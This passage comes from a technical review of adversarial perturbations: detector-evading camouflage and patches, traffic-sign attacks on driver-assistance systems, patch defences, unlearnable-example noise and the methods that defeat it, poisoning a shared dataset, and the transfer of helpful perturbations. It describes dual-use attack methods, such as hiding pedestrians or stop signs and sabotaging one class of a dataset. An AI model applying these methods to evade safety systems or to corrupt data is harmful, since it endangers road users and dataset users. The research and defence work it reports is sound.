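The final pattern worked well in simulation, but YOLOv8 detected the toy truck better with it than with no camouflage. Xie and colleagues still describe their method as effective in real-world scenarios. The middle row offers some support for this, because the final pattern reduced AP compared with the background colours alone. An older and much less natural pattern hid the toy truck better, with an AP of 0.715 for YOLOv8 and 0.619 for GroundingDINO.

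Keeping the pattern natural made it less effective against the detector in simulation too. When Xie and colleagues removed the terms that kept it natural, YOLOv8's AP fell from 0.218 to 0.124, but GPT-4o's rating dropped from 5.9 to 3.8.

These ratings measure whether a pattern looks suspicious, not whether people overlook the object. A truck with an ordinary-looking paint job is still easy to see. Similarly, *VFACamou* (2026) reports wearable patterns that look natural and make detectors less likely to find the wearer, but looking natural does not hide the wearer from people.

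### Distance, angle and light

A single average can hide the conditions under which a pattern fails. To vary the conditions one at a time, Bagley and colleagues attached a screen to life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and filmed them in a laboratory. The screen showed each patch in the same position, and for comparison it showed random noise or was left blank. The camera was 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side.

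The trained patches generally had less effect at greater distances, though with large, irregular jumps. The detector also became less confident about unpatched cut-outs as the camera moved away, so each distance needs its own control. In tests on real people, the patches worked only some of the time and failed in most cases where the wearer shifted or turned them. Even the laboratory results may not carry over to clothing, because a glowing screen differs from printed cloth.

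Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 30 patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres. They found that the patches became less effective as the camera moved back, with average precision (AP) rising from about 60 to 85 per cent.

Studies disagree about how lighting affects these attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that brighter light weakened them. Di and colleagues concluded that dim light weakened them, because YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car in 7.6 per cent of evening images, compared with 17.0 per cent by day. But they give no evening figures for the plain car, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the camouflage from that of the light. Both findings could also be right, if glare and darkness each obscure the pattern.

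### Hiding an object for long enough

A camera usually captures an object in many successive frames, and one detection may be enough to reveal it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found this in commercial driver-assistance systems. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four vehicle models still responded as though the sign were there.

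To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must succeed at every moment when the system could register it. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates over m successive stretches of road, and the outcomes are independent, then

overall success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

If outcomes are independent, an attack that works 90 per cent of the time in each of five stretches works in all five 59 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per stretch, that falls to 3 per cent. These figures are probably too low, since a pattern that works in one frame is likely to work in the next.

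Wang, Xie and colleagues used a version of this formula to recalculate the results of an earlier attack on stop signs. The attack succeeded in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but its estimated overall success rate was 6.6 per cent. It hid the sign in nearly every frame at 20 to 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The calculation counts a late detection as a failed attack, although a car at 25 miles per hour covers about 11 metres per second and may be unable to stop in time.

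They also tested printed attacks on the four vehicle models, using patterns computed on other detectors. Of 30 combinations of vehicle, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three runs, and two succeeded every time. Memory can't explain all the failures, because every attack also failed on the one vehicle model that did not remember signs. The patterns probably failed to transfer to that model's detector.

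Memory instead helps an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, because one mistaken detection is enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97 per cent success rate for false signs on production vehicles.

Tracking software links detections of the same object across frames, so it can bridge short gaps in detection. However, an attack can break these links without hiding the object. The patches in *PapMOT* (2025) caused a tracker to assign a person a new identity within 30 frames, even though the system still detected the person.

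### Uses and misuse

Patterns that hide objects from detectors can protect people from automated surveillance and help developers find a detector's weaknesses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose training detectors on their camouflage to make the detectors more robust. The same patterns could help an intruder get past a security camera or conceal a stop sign from a car. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both the privacy uses and the risk that people could evade surveillance for malicious purposes.

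Bagley and colleagues warn that a patch could make a pedestrian undetectable to an autonomous vehicle, and this danger extends to people who wear one only for privacy. A patch is also an unreliable way to protect privacy. A surveillance camera may record a person in hundreds of frames, and its operator may need only one detection. A human watching the footage will still see the wearer, and may notice them sooner because of the patch.

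Researchers can limit the risk from their tests. After Wang, Xie and colleagues found the two successful attacks, they told the manufacturer and did not publish which vehicle model was affected.

### Defences and their measured effect

Most defences try to find a patch and remove it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on a collection of 94,000 images, which they made with 13 kinds of attack and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average AP for people was 30.7 per cent. Three defences raised it to about 76 per cent:

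- NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that do not resemble ordinary images. It had the highest average, 76.5 per cent, and was among the faster methods.
- PAD separates the image into regions and looks for ones that do not fit their surroundings. It takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car.
- NAPGuard is a detector trained to recognise patches. It located them most accurately, but NutNet still did slightly better at restoring the detection of people.

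The averages hide weaker results for some combinations of detector and attack. The worst was 55.8 per cent for NutNet, 41.0 per cent for PAD and 46.9 per cent for NAPGuard. The defences were also less effective against natural-looking patches, although these did less damage to undefended detectors. Two such attacks left AP above 70 per cent without any defence.

Training defences on more varied patches helped. One defence, SAC, had an AP of only 4.2 per cent against a kind of patch missing from its original training data, but reached 71.3 per cent after retraining on the new collection, which also excluded that kind. Adyolo, another defence, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 per cent on the same patches, so varied training data does not guarantee that a defence will recognise a new kind of patch.

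Defences that had done well on digital images generally also did well in tests with printed patches. The exception was PAD, which sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. Because a defence can itself hide people from the detector, its effect on unpatched images matters as much as its effect on patched ones.

Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. For example, an attacker can use a smoother patch to defeat a defence that looks for abrupt changes in colour. PAD resisted best, partly because it is hard to compute useful gradients through it, according to Zheng and colleagues. A better attack may overcome that kind of difficulty, as Croce and colleagues' tests showed for classifiers.

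Switching to a transformer-based detector is not a dependable defence either. *DisPatch* (2025) found the transformer DETR more robust to hiding patches than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, but in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of 11 detectors, the related DDETR had the lowest undefended AP, at 4.6 per cent.

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against any attack that meets stated conditions. In a test with one patch per scene on YOLOv3, the certified defence ObjectSeeker raised AP from 32.2 to 69.2 per cent, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, reached 87.4. ObjectSeeker must check many possible patch locations, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. Its guarantee holds only within limits on the number and size of patches, which an attacker can exceed.

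## Keeping images from being learned in training

A company can collect photographs that people post online, train a model on them, and then recognise those people in unaltered pictures. To guard against this, the owner of the photographs can add error-minimising noise before publishing them. This noise is a perturbation that lowers the loss, so that a network trained on the photographs learns little from them. The literature also calls such methods availability attacks, generalisation attacks and delusive attacks.

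### Making the noise

When the owner publishes the images, the company's network does not exist yet. Huang and colleagues therefore train a source model of their own and optimise the noise alongside it. Both searches minimise the same loss:

minimise over w and d₁, …, dₙ the average of L(f_w(xᵢ + dᵢ), yᵢ), with each dᵢ inside the budget

Here w stands for the source model's weights, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its true label and dᵢ its noise. Adversarial training, by contrast, maximises over the noise. The procedure is:

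1. Start with a source model with random weights.
2. Train it for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
3. Run PGD downhill on each image to lower the model's loss on the true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model's error rate on the altered images falls below a set threshold.
5. Publish the altered images and keep the originals private.

The source model trains only briefly in each round. A fully trained model would already have a low loss on the original images, so the noise could presumably lower it only a little.

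The noise can be different for every image or the same for a whole class. A per-class pattern takes less work, and the owner can add it to new photographs later, but it is also easier to remove. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) warns that if one image leaks, a company could strip the pattern from all the others.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ordinary test images after training from scratch on either the original images or the altered ones. The perturbation budget was 8/255. Guessing would score 10 per cent on the first two datasets and 1 per cent on the others.

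| Training images | Per-image noise, original → altered | Per-class noise, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet, 100 labels | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

Huang and colleagues also tried the method on faces. They protected the photographs of 50 people in a collection of 10,575, using a separate set of 100 celebrities to make the noise. The trained network recognised the protected people in 16 per cent of their unaltered photographs and everyone else in 86 per cent. But it was still good at telling whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the unprotected people. Large face-recognition systems usually work by comparing faces this way, so the 16 per cent figure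 overstates the protection a user could expect.

### Why the network learns so little

Huang and colleagues argue that per-image noise works by leaving the network nothing to learn. An image whose true label already has a probability near 1 produces almost no gradient, so training on it barely changes the weights. They suggest that with per-class noise, the network learns to associate the noise pattern with the label.

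The first explanation is incomplete because the noise brings the loss close to zero on the source model, but the company trains a different network. If that network starts with random weights, it gives each of ten labels a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about 2.3 with or without the noise. It therefore still has much to learn, and the noise must affect what it learns.

Yu and colleagues argue that a network trained on images with error-minimising noise learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the grass around cows. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the noise alone. It fitted the noise with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.9 per cent for the original CIFAR-10 images.

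They then made artificial noise without minimising any loss. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around it, and turned each coordinate into a small square of uniform brightness. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise scored 13.54 per cent, compared with 19.93 per cent for error-minimising noise. The artificial noise took under 3 seconds to make, and the error-minimising noise took about an hour. So an easy pattern is enough to spoil the training data, even without a low loss on a source model.

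*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) gives further evidence against the first explanation. Its noise pushes each training image towards a wrong label, which should raise the loss on the true one. In the same face test, this noise cut accuracy on the protected people to 8 per cent, half the figure for error-minimising noise. Huang and colleagues had found that per-image loss-raising noise did not stop a network from learning, but they used 20 PGD steps, while the later method used 250.

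The shortcut need not be as simple as Yu and colleagues supposed. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, autoregressive noise, in which a fixed formula generates each pixel from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted this noise with only 39.58 per cent accuracy, less than on the original images, yet a network trained on the altered images scored 13.77 per cent. A small two-layer convolutional network can tell the patterns apart, so they are still easy for an image classifier to learn.

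Low test accuracy also doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing useful. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on altered images, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer on 5,000 original images. With the noise from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, the best network then reached 69.99 per cent, so it had learned useful features that its old final layer did not use. Error-minimising noise prevented much more of this learning. The best networks reached 39.56 per cent with per-image noise and 34.09 per cent with per-class noise, compared with 35.97 per cent for a network with random weights.

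The shortcut explanation has the better evidence, and researchers now design noise based on it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), for example, generates its noise using only linear classifiers.

### Partly protected datasets

A company that scrapes the web will collect mostly unprotected images. Huang and colleagues simulated this by protecting only some of the CIFAR-10 training images. They compared the resulting network with one trained on the unprotected images alone, as if the owners of the protected images had never published them.

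| Share protected | Unprotected images only | Unprotected plus protected (per-image noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% |

The high accuracy in the last column does not mean that the protection failed, because most of it comes from the unprotected images. The useful question is how much the protected images add. Let A be the accuracy with all the original images, B the accuracy without the images in question, and C the accuracy with their protected versions. The share of their training value that survives is

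(C − B) / (A − B)

A result of 0 means publishing the protected images was no more useful to the company than withholding them, and 1 means the noise did nothing. With A = 94.95, the result is 0.24 when 80 per cent of the images are protected and 0.41 when 60 per cent are. The protected images kept a substantial part of their value. But these estimates depend on small differences between training runs. When Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with 80 per cent protected, the noisy images added only 0.3 points to 86.5.

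The noise is more effective when it covers an entire class. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, adding error-minimising noise to every training image of one CIFAR-10 class reduced accuracy on that class to 2.4 per cent, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6 per cent. For somebody who wants to avoid recognition, the class is all the pictures of their face, and it may be only partly covered because friends may post unprotected ones.

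### Adversarial training and projection

Huang and colleagues found that four kinds of data augmentation, which vary the training images at random, raised accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 to at most 58.51 per cent. Adversarial training raised it to about 79 per cent. If the attack used in training is allowed to change an image as much as the noise is, it can cancel the noise completely.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got better results from adversarial training and also introduced a cheaper countermeasure called orthogonal projection. It trains a linear classifier on the altered images, which gives one list of pixel weights per class. These lists often resemble the noise patterns. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same directions as the weight lists, the cleaned images are

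X_clean = (I − QQᵀ) X

This removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the company then trains its network on what remains.

| CIFAR-10 training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Per-image error-minimising noise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Per-class error-minimising noise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
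| Noise designed to resist adversarial training | 26.86% | 87.07% | 25.83% |
| Error-minimising noise plus one altered pixel | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

Adversarial training on the perturbed images reached almost the same accuracy as adversarial training on the original images, even when other researchers had designed the noise to resist it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute that success to different training settings. The method in the last row resisted adversarial training best, but it can change its single altered pixel by any amount, which violates the usual perturbation budget. With a three-step attack, adversarial training needs roughly four times the computation of ordinary training and lowers accuracy on original images by about 7 points.

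### Pre-trained models

Most developers now fine-tune a network already trained on a large collection of images instead of starting from random weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that fine-tuning removes much of the protection, even when the developer does nothing deliberate to defeat it. On CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet reached 61.82 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.42 per cent for a network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning gave 55.53 per cent accuracy with the noise and 55.73 per cent without it. Generating the noise with a pre-trained source model lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 59.84 per cent.

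A pre-trained network already has features that separate cats from trucks, so it can connect those features to the labels about as easily as it can learn the shortcut. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the pre-trained layers with random ones a few at a time, and accuracy on protected data fell as they replaced more.

In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied which layers matter most by freezing parts of a pre-trained ResNet-18 and fine-tuning the rest on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise. Accuracy was 43.15 per cent with the last two of the four blocks frozen and 64.93 per cent with the first two frozen. With autoregressive noise, it was 12.41 and 79.27 per cent respectively. The researchers conclude that early layers trained on natural images filter out noise that does not resemble natural features. They propose noise that imitates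 such features in the early layers, and report that it still works when those layers are frozen.

Li, Xu and colleagues' remedy, BAIT, ties the noise to wrong labels. It first fits a pre-trained source model to images carrying the noise of their own class. It then adjusts the noise so that the model has a low loss on "truck" for a cat image carrying the "truck" noise, which requires the noise to override the features the model has already learned. Training starts with wrong labels that are likely under the model and ends with the least likely ones.

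The table shows the accuracy of the pre-trained ResNet-18 after fine-tuning, with and without JPEG compression of the training images. Lower quality settings discard more detail.

| Processing of training images | Original images | Error-minimising noise | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.10% | 61.82% | 14.40% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 82.64% | 68.22% | 15.91% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 80.03% | 69.91% | 17.12% |
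| JPEG, quality 20 | 75.64% | 74.18% | 27.48% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 73.95% | 74.46% | 68.08% |

Strong compression entirely removes the effect of error-minimising noise. BAIT fails only at the lowest quality, a result Li, Xu and colleagues discount because the images are then visibly damaged. But a company that only wants to train on the images may not care how they look, and the resulting accuracy of 68.08 per cent is only 16 points below what it would get from the uncompressed originals. BAIT's main tests covered compression and data augmentation but not adversarial training, the countermeasure that had worked best against earlier noise.

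### Attempts at a guarantee

Some training method has tended to defeat each new kind of noise, so a mathematical guarantee would be valuable. Wang, Ni and colleagues describe one attempt in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024). Their method smooths over a model's parameters to calculate an upper limit on the test accuracy that training can achieve. Such a limit normally covers only models whose weights lie within a certain distance of the ones examined, so it may not apply to a company's network.

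Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, change images to increase the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have because the classes overlap. This is the opposite approach to error-minimising noise. They estimate the Bayes error by checking how often images with similar embeddings have different labels. Their noise raised the estimate for CIFAR-10 from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and a network trained from scratch on the altered images scored 28.12 per cent.

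They prove that their procedure cannot lower this estimate, which is much weaker than proving a limit on a trained network's accuracy. The estimate also depends on the ResNet-18 that produces the embeddings. People can still label the altered images, so the classes overlap for that network but not for every possible classifier. In their own test, adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5 per cent.

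### Noise that nobody can update

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, object that all such protection has to work against methods that do not yet exist. Once a company has copied a photograph, the photograph's owner cannot change the noise in that copy, and the company can try again whenever a better training method appears. Newer noise protects only newer photographs, and since a face changes slowly, the old ones stay useful for years.

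Their experiments used Fawkes and LowKey, two tools for protecting photographs from face recognition. Neither uses error-minimising noise. Both shift a photograph's embedding so that a system will not match it with unaltered pictures of the same person. Against an ordinary recogniser, the tools raised its error rate for a protected person from 8 per cent to between 55 and 77 per cent. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then tried two responses:

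- **Adapting to the tool.** They ran the tools on other people's photographs and fine-tuned the recogniser on both versions. Protected people were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. A detector trained on the tools' output also found altered photographs with 99.8 per cent precision and recall.
- **Waiting.** An updated version of Fawkes caused a 100 per cent error rate on the recogniser it targeted but failed against MagFace, a newer one. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed against a recogniser built from CLIP. When half of a person's photographs carried the older Fawkes noise and half the newer, the error rate on the targeted recogniser was only 6 per cent.

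Error-minimising noise fits the argument well. Its 2021 version gives little protection against fine-tuned networks, and nobody can now add BAIT to photographs that companies copied five years ago. A company would not have had to wait to get around the noise, because pre-trained ImageNet networks were already common in 2021.

BAIT and the noise of Wang, Ni and colleagues protect images against a training method that defeated earlier noise, but they do not answer the objection, which concerns later training methods. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider a tool that adds secret randomness for each user, so that a company could not learn to undo one user's noise by studying another's. They call its design an open problem, and the tool would still not stop a company that waits for a better method. They conclude that people need legislation.

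Protection can be worthwhile even if it is temporary. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, suggests measuring how much extra data, computation or adaptation a company needs to recover a usable model. Noise that makes training several times more expensive might deter a company that scrapes millions of images and has no interest in any one person. It would do little against a determined stalker or police force, and a delay of a few years helps least for images of faces.

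### Other protective signals

The survey sorts protective signals by the point at which they interfere with the use of an image.

| Signal | What it interferes with | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy filter | Recognition of a person in the published photograph | The service fails to identify them |
| Unlearnable example | Training on the published image | The trained model does badly on other, unaltered images |
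| Generative safeguard | Editing or imitation by an existing image generator | The output is unusable |
| Adversarial CAPTCHA | Automated access to a website | The bot fails the test and people pass it |
| Provenance signal | Nothing; it supports a later claim of misuse | A checker can still find the signal |

People who protect their images with unlearnable examples are unlikely to find out whether the protection worked. It has to remain effective throughout a training run whose network, settings and other data they will never see, and any failure shows up only in how the finished model handles other pictures. A privacy filter is easier to check because a user can try it on an existing recognition service.

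The categories overlap. The survey lists Fawkes and LowKey as privacy filters, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues treat them as attacks on training data. Their main experiments, though, kept the recogniser's weights fixed and used the protected photographs as a reference collection for comparison with new pictures.

The survey rates each method on how much access to the target it needs, which countermeasures it has survived, and whether anyone has tested it outside the laboratory. Error-minimising noise needs no access to the company's model, but the survey classes the original method as non-adaptive. Only one of the unlearnable examples aimed at classifiers and other non-generative models has an external evaluation.

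### Testing a protection

Low accuracy after ordinary training is weak evidence that the images are protected, because the company chooses the training method. The tester should try several methods and judge the protection by the highest accuracy any of them reaches. These should include at least compression, adversarial training, orthogonal projection and fine-tuning with the early layers frozen. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments with per-class error-minimising noise, the highest accuracy was 89.98 per cent, compared with 14.49 per cent after ordinary training.

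Each countermeasure also needs its own control with the original images. At JPEG quality 10, error-minimising noise gave 74.46 per cent and the original images gave 73.95, so the compression caused the whole drop from the usual 84.10. Without the control, that drop could look like partial protection from the noise.

The networks used to test the noise should differ in design as well as in training. Huang and colleagues made per-image noise for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18, and it limited a DenseNet-121 to 20.25 per cent accuracy and a VGG-11 to 29.00 per cent. Li, Xu and colleagues found that, among pre-trained networks, vision transformers resisted such noise best, with accuracy staying above 90 per cent against one of the older methods.

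If a protection is meant for one person or class, the tester should report accuracy on that class separately and repeat the test with a few unprotected images added. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one unprotected photograph could greatly weaken the face-protection tools. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a new final layer on original images, which shows whether the network has learned useful features despite its low score.

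### Sabotaging a shared dataset

The same altered images can harm people who are entitled to train on them. Many datasets combine contributions from volunteers, hospitals or companies, and a contributor could add noise to their images to spoil the resulting model. The images look normal and their labels are correct, so someone looking through them would find nothing wrong.

Error-minimising noise is a poor way to lower a model's overall accuracy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a network on half of CIFAR-10 and got 91.16 per cent accuracy. When they added the other half with error-minimising noise, accuracy rose to 92.51 per cent. When they instead used their own noise, which raises the Bayes error, accuracy fell to 69.68 per cent. The attacker in that test supplied half of the data, which would be unusual in a large shared collection.

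Someone who supplies nearly all the images of one class could do more harm with error-minimising noise. When Yu and colleagues altered one class, the model almost never recognised that class, but overall accuracy would still have been about 85 per cent. With 100 classes, overall accuracy would barely change. If the test images came from the same contributor and carried the same per-class noise, the failure might not show up at all.

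This could also happen without malice. Yu and colleagues suggest that patients with a particular disease may want more protection for their medical images than healthy people do. If a hospital kept only the protected versions, a diagnostic model it trained with the patients' consent could miss that disease.

The maintainer of a shared dataset can train with and without each large contribution and compare the accuracy for every class, using test images from an independent source. If accuracy on a class falls after more correctly labelled examples of it are added, that is a strong warning sign. If retraining takes too much compute, adversarial training offers some protection, although it recovered less accuracy against Zhang, Sun and colleagues' noise than against error-minimising noise.

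## Testing whether a perturbation works on other models

A perturbation that lowers one model's loss may do nothing for another, and how much this matters depends on the use. A photographer preparing pictures for one known service needs the change to work only there. A road engineer needs a marking that works for every passing car, and one that helped some makers' cars but caused errors in others could be worse than none. Someone altering test images to make a bad model look better may not have access to its weights, and a pedestrian hiding from a detector usually doesn't, so both may have to rely on transfer from another model. Sometimes the designer doesn't want the effect to transfer, as when a company wants only its own software to benefit.

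### Why a change might carry over

For a small change, transfer depends mainly on the angle between the two models' input gradients. Suppose the designer moves an image a distance r straight down the source model's gradient. If g is the unseen model's gradient and θ is the angle between the two, the unseen model's loss changes by about

−r × ‖g‖ × cos θ

With a cosine of 0.5, the change lowers the unseen model's loss half as much as a change made for that model would. With a cosine of 0 it has no effect, and with a negative cosine it raises the loss.

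Two models may have similar gradients because they have learned similar features. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such features in ordinary attacks. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they computed perturbations on 270 networks, using ten noisy copies of the photograph, and averaged the 2,700 results. A perturbation from one network looked like noise, but the averages contained recognisable sharks and frogs. Volunteers shown only the averages from one type of attack chose the right label out of 20 in 80.7 per cent of cases.

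The averaged perturbations also reduced accuracy more. On average, four test networks classified 81.8 per cent of the original photographs correctly. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 reduced this to 63.3 per cent, even though that network was one of the four. The averaged perturbations, scaled to the same size, reduced it to 13.2 per cent.

The shapes in these perturbations were negatives of the object in the photograph, so adding them lowered the contrast of the features that the networks relied on. Reversing such an attack should strengthen features the object already has. This is a reason to expect perturbations that lower the loss to transfer too, at least for short steps, where they are roughly the opposite of those that raise it.

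In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) found a simple component of this shared direction. They averaged attacks on ten classifiers and compared the result with the image's fine detail, extracted with a filter that compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. The cosine between the two was about −0.2, while two random directions in images of that size would typically have a cosine of about ±0.003. For an attack on only one classifier, the cosine was close to zero.

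The negative sign means that attacks tend to weaken fine detail, so Liang and Pun tried ordinary sharpening to strengthen it, which needs neither a source model nor a label. Sharpening cut the average success rate of targeted attacks computed on other models from 10.7 to 4.1 per cent. But it hardly changed accuracy on unattacked images, so on balance it did not correct the classifiers' existing mistakes.

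There is also a mathematical argument for transfer. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of random numbers into an image. Changing the list by some distance moves the image at most L times as far. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and neither gives any one label to more than a share ½ − δ. Then the share of images for which a single change of length at most η alters both predictions is at least

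1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²)) − 2δ

If each classifier is wrong on at most 2.5 per cent of images, the two classifiers disagree on at most 5 per cent, so δ = 0.05. For η = 2L, the bound is 1 − 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.73, so on at least 73 per cent of images the same perturbation changes both classifiers' predictions.

The bound gives little support to the idea that helpful perturbations work on other models. It guarantees that a shared change exists, but not that a search on one classifier will find it, and it does not determine which labels the classifiers will give afterwards. It also allows exceptions on 27 per cent of images, which could include every image that either classifier gets wrong. The change need not be small. With L = 1 and a list of 100 random numbers, a typical image has a length of about 10, so a change of length 2 is a fifth as long as the image.

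Developers can also deliberately reduce transfer. *TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer between two models and uses them to train groups of models with more varied gradients, so that an attack on one works less well on the others. This training would probably make helpful markings transfer less well too.

### Why one particular label is harder

A helpful perturbation, like a targeted attack, has to produce one particular answer. The perturbations that do this vary more from model to model than those that cause any error.

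Menn and colleagues found that when they tried to turn a car into a snake, different networks added different features, which tended to cancel when averaged. Turning a hen into a cock gave more consistent results, because the networks all enlarged and reddened the crest. Classifiers often confuse similar classes, such as breeds of dog, so correcting a mistake may be more like turning a hen into a cock than a car into a snake. If so, helpful changes would transfer better than targeted attacks towards an arbitrary label, but this needs to be tested directly.

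### Helpful noise in music

One of the clearest direct tests comes from audio. *Amicable examples for informed source separation* (Takahashi and Mitsufuji, 2021) studies software that splits a song into vocals, drums, bass and everything else. A music producer has the separate tracks, so they know the correct output and can add faint noise to the mixed song before release to help a listener's software separate it better.

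The noise, ν, minimises

‖f(x + ν) − y‖² + λ × C(ν)

where x is the mixed song, y is the set of true tracks and f is the separation software. The loss here is squared error instead of cross-entropy. C(ν) penalises noise that is loud compared with the music at that moment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a listening test, 40 audio engineers did no better than chance at telling the altered clips from the originals.

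Takahashi and Mitsufuji computed the noise on the model UMX-HQ and tested it on three others, using ten-second clips from 50 songs. The scores are signal-to-distortion ratios in decibels (dB), where higher is better.

| Model | Relation to the source model | Original song | With noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMX-HQ | Source model | 5.24 | 7.21 | +1.97 |
| UMX | Same design, trained on compressed copies of the same songs | 5.20 | 6.10 | +0.90 |
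| Demucs | Different design | 5.09 | 5.16 | +0.07 |
| D3Net | Different design | 5.63 | 5.66 | +0.03 |

Their headline gain on the source model is slightly larger, at 2.23 dB, and the gain generally increases as the noise gets louder. Nearly half of the gain carried over to UMX, but less than 4 per cent carried over to the other two models, and differences that small could be due to chance. All four models were trained on the same songs, so sharing training data was not enough for the noise to transfer.

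They then computed noise on two models at once, UMX-HQ and a version of Demucs trained on 150 additional songs, by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. The noise improved UMX-HQ by 1.63 dB and Demucs by 2.09 dB. Because the noise was optimised on both models, this does not show that it would help a third.

Giving Demucs a negative weight produced noise that improved UMX-HQ by 1.62 dB and worsened Demucs by 6.21 dB. The gain on UMX-HQ was almost the same whether the noise helped or harmed Demucs, which suggests that the two models respond to largely separate parts of the noise. A test on one model therefore cannot rule out serious harm to another, which would be a safety problem for a road sign.

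### Helpful changes to images

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Transferability of Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested a visible change on six models that answer questions about images. They shrank each image from 224 to 164 pixels square and filled the space around it with a visual prompt, a learned border 30 pixels wide that is the same for every image in a task.

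A border optimised only to lower the source model's loss often reduced accuracy on the other models. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained a border on MiniGPT-4 for CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 87.35 to 92.40 per cent on MiniGPT-4 but fell from 89.23 to 78.85 per cent on another model, BLIVA. Images of different classes also became harder to tell apart in the other models' internal features.

Their remedy adds two terms to the loss. The first raises the loss as the border moves the source model's internal features further from those of the original image. The second lowers the loss as the border makes the image more similar, as measured by CLIP, to a text description of the right answer, so CLIP serves as an additional source model.

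The published averages cover all six models, including the ones used to make the border. The table below averages only the four that were never used to make it: BLIP2, VPGTrans, BLIVA and VisualGLM. It shows the change in accuracy from the original images, in percentage points.

| Task | Plain border, from MiniGPT-4 | Improved border, from MiniGPT-4 | Improved border, from InstructBLIP | Improved border, from both |
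|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −5.9 | +1.8 | +6.5 | +7.1 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | +0.8 | +3.3 | +6.5 | +6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | +6.0 | +21.6 | +23.7 | +23.3 |
| CLEVR (counting objects) | −0.5 | +6.3 | +19.3 | +9.4 |

The improved borders helped on every task, which is good evidence that a helpful change can transfer. The largest gains came on tasks the models had done badly on, such as reading house numbers, where the four models had averaged about 30 per cent. A border might help on these tasks partly by indicating what kind of answer is required.

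The averages include some failures. For example, the improved border from MiniGPT-4 reduced VisualGLM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.81 to 87.53 per cent. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that borders transfer less well to VisualGLM because its language model has a different design from the others'. All six models date from 2023, and some are closely related, so the results may not hold for current models.

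Wang, Chang and colleagues designed faint preemptive perturbations to protect images from attacks, but they also measured the effect on unattacked images. Across ten unseen CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbations raised average accuracy from 90.3 to 94.2 per cent. The gain was largest on the weakest network, whose accuracy rose from 84.1 to 91.6 per cent.

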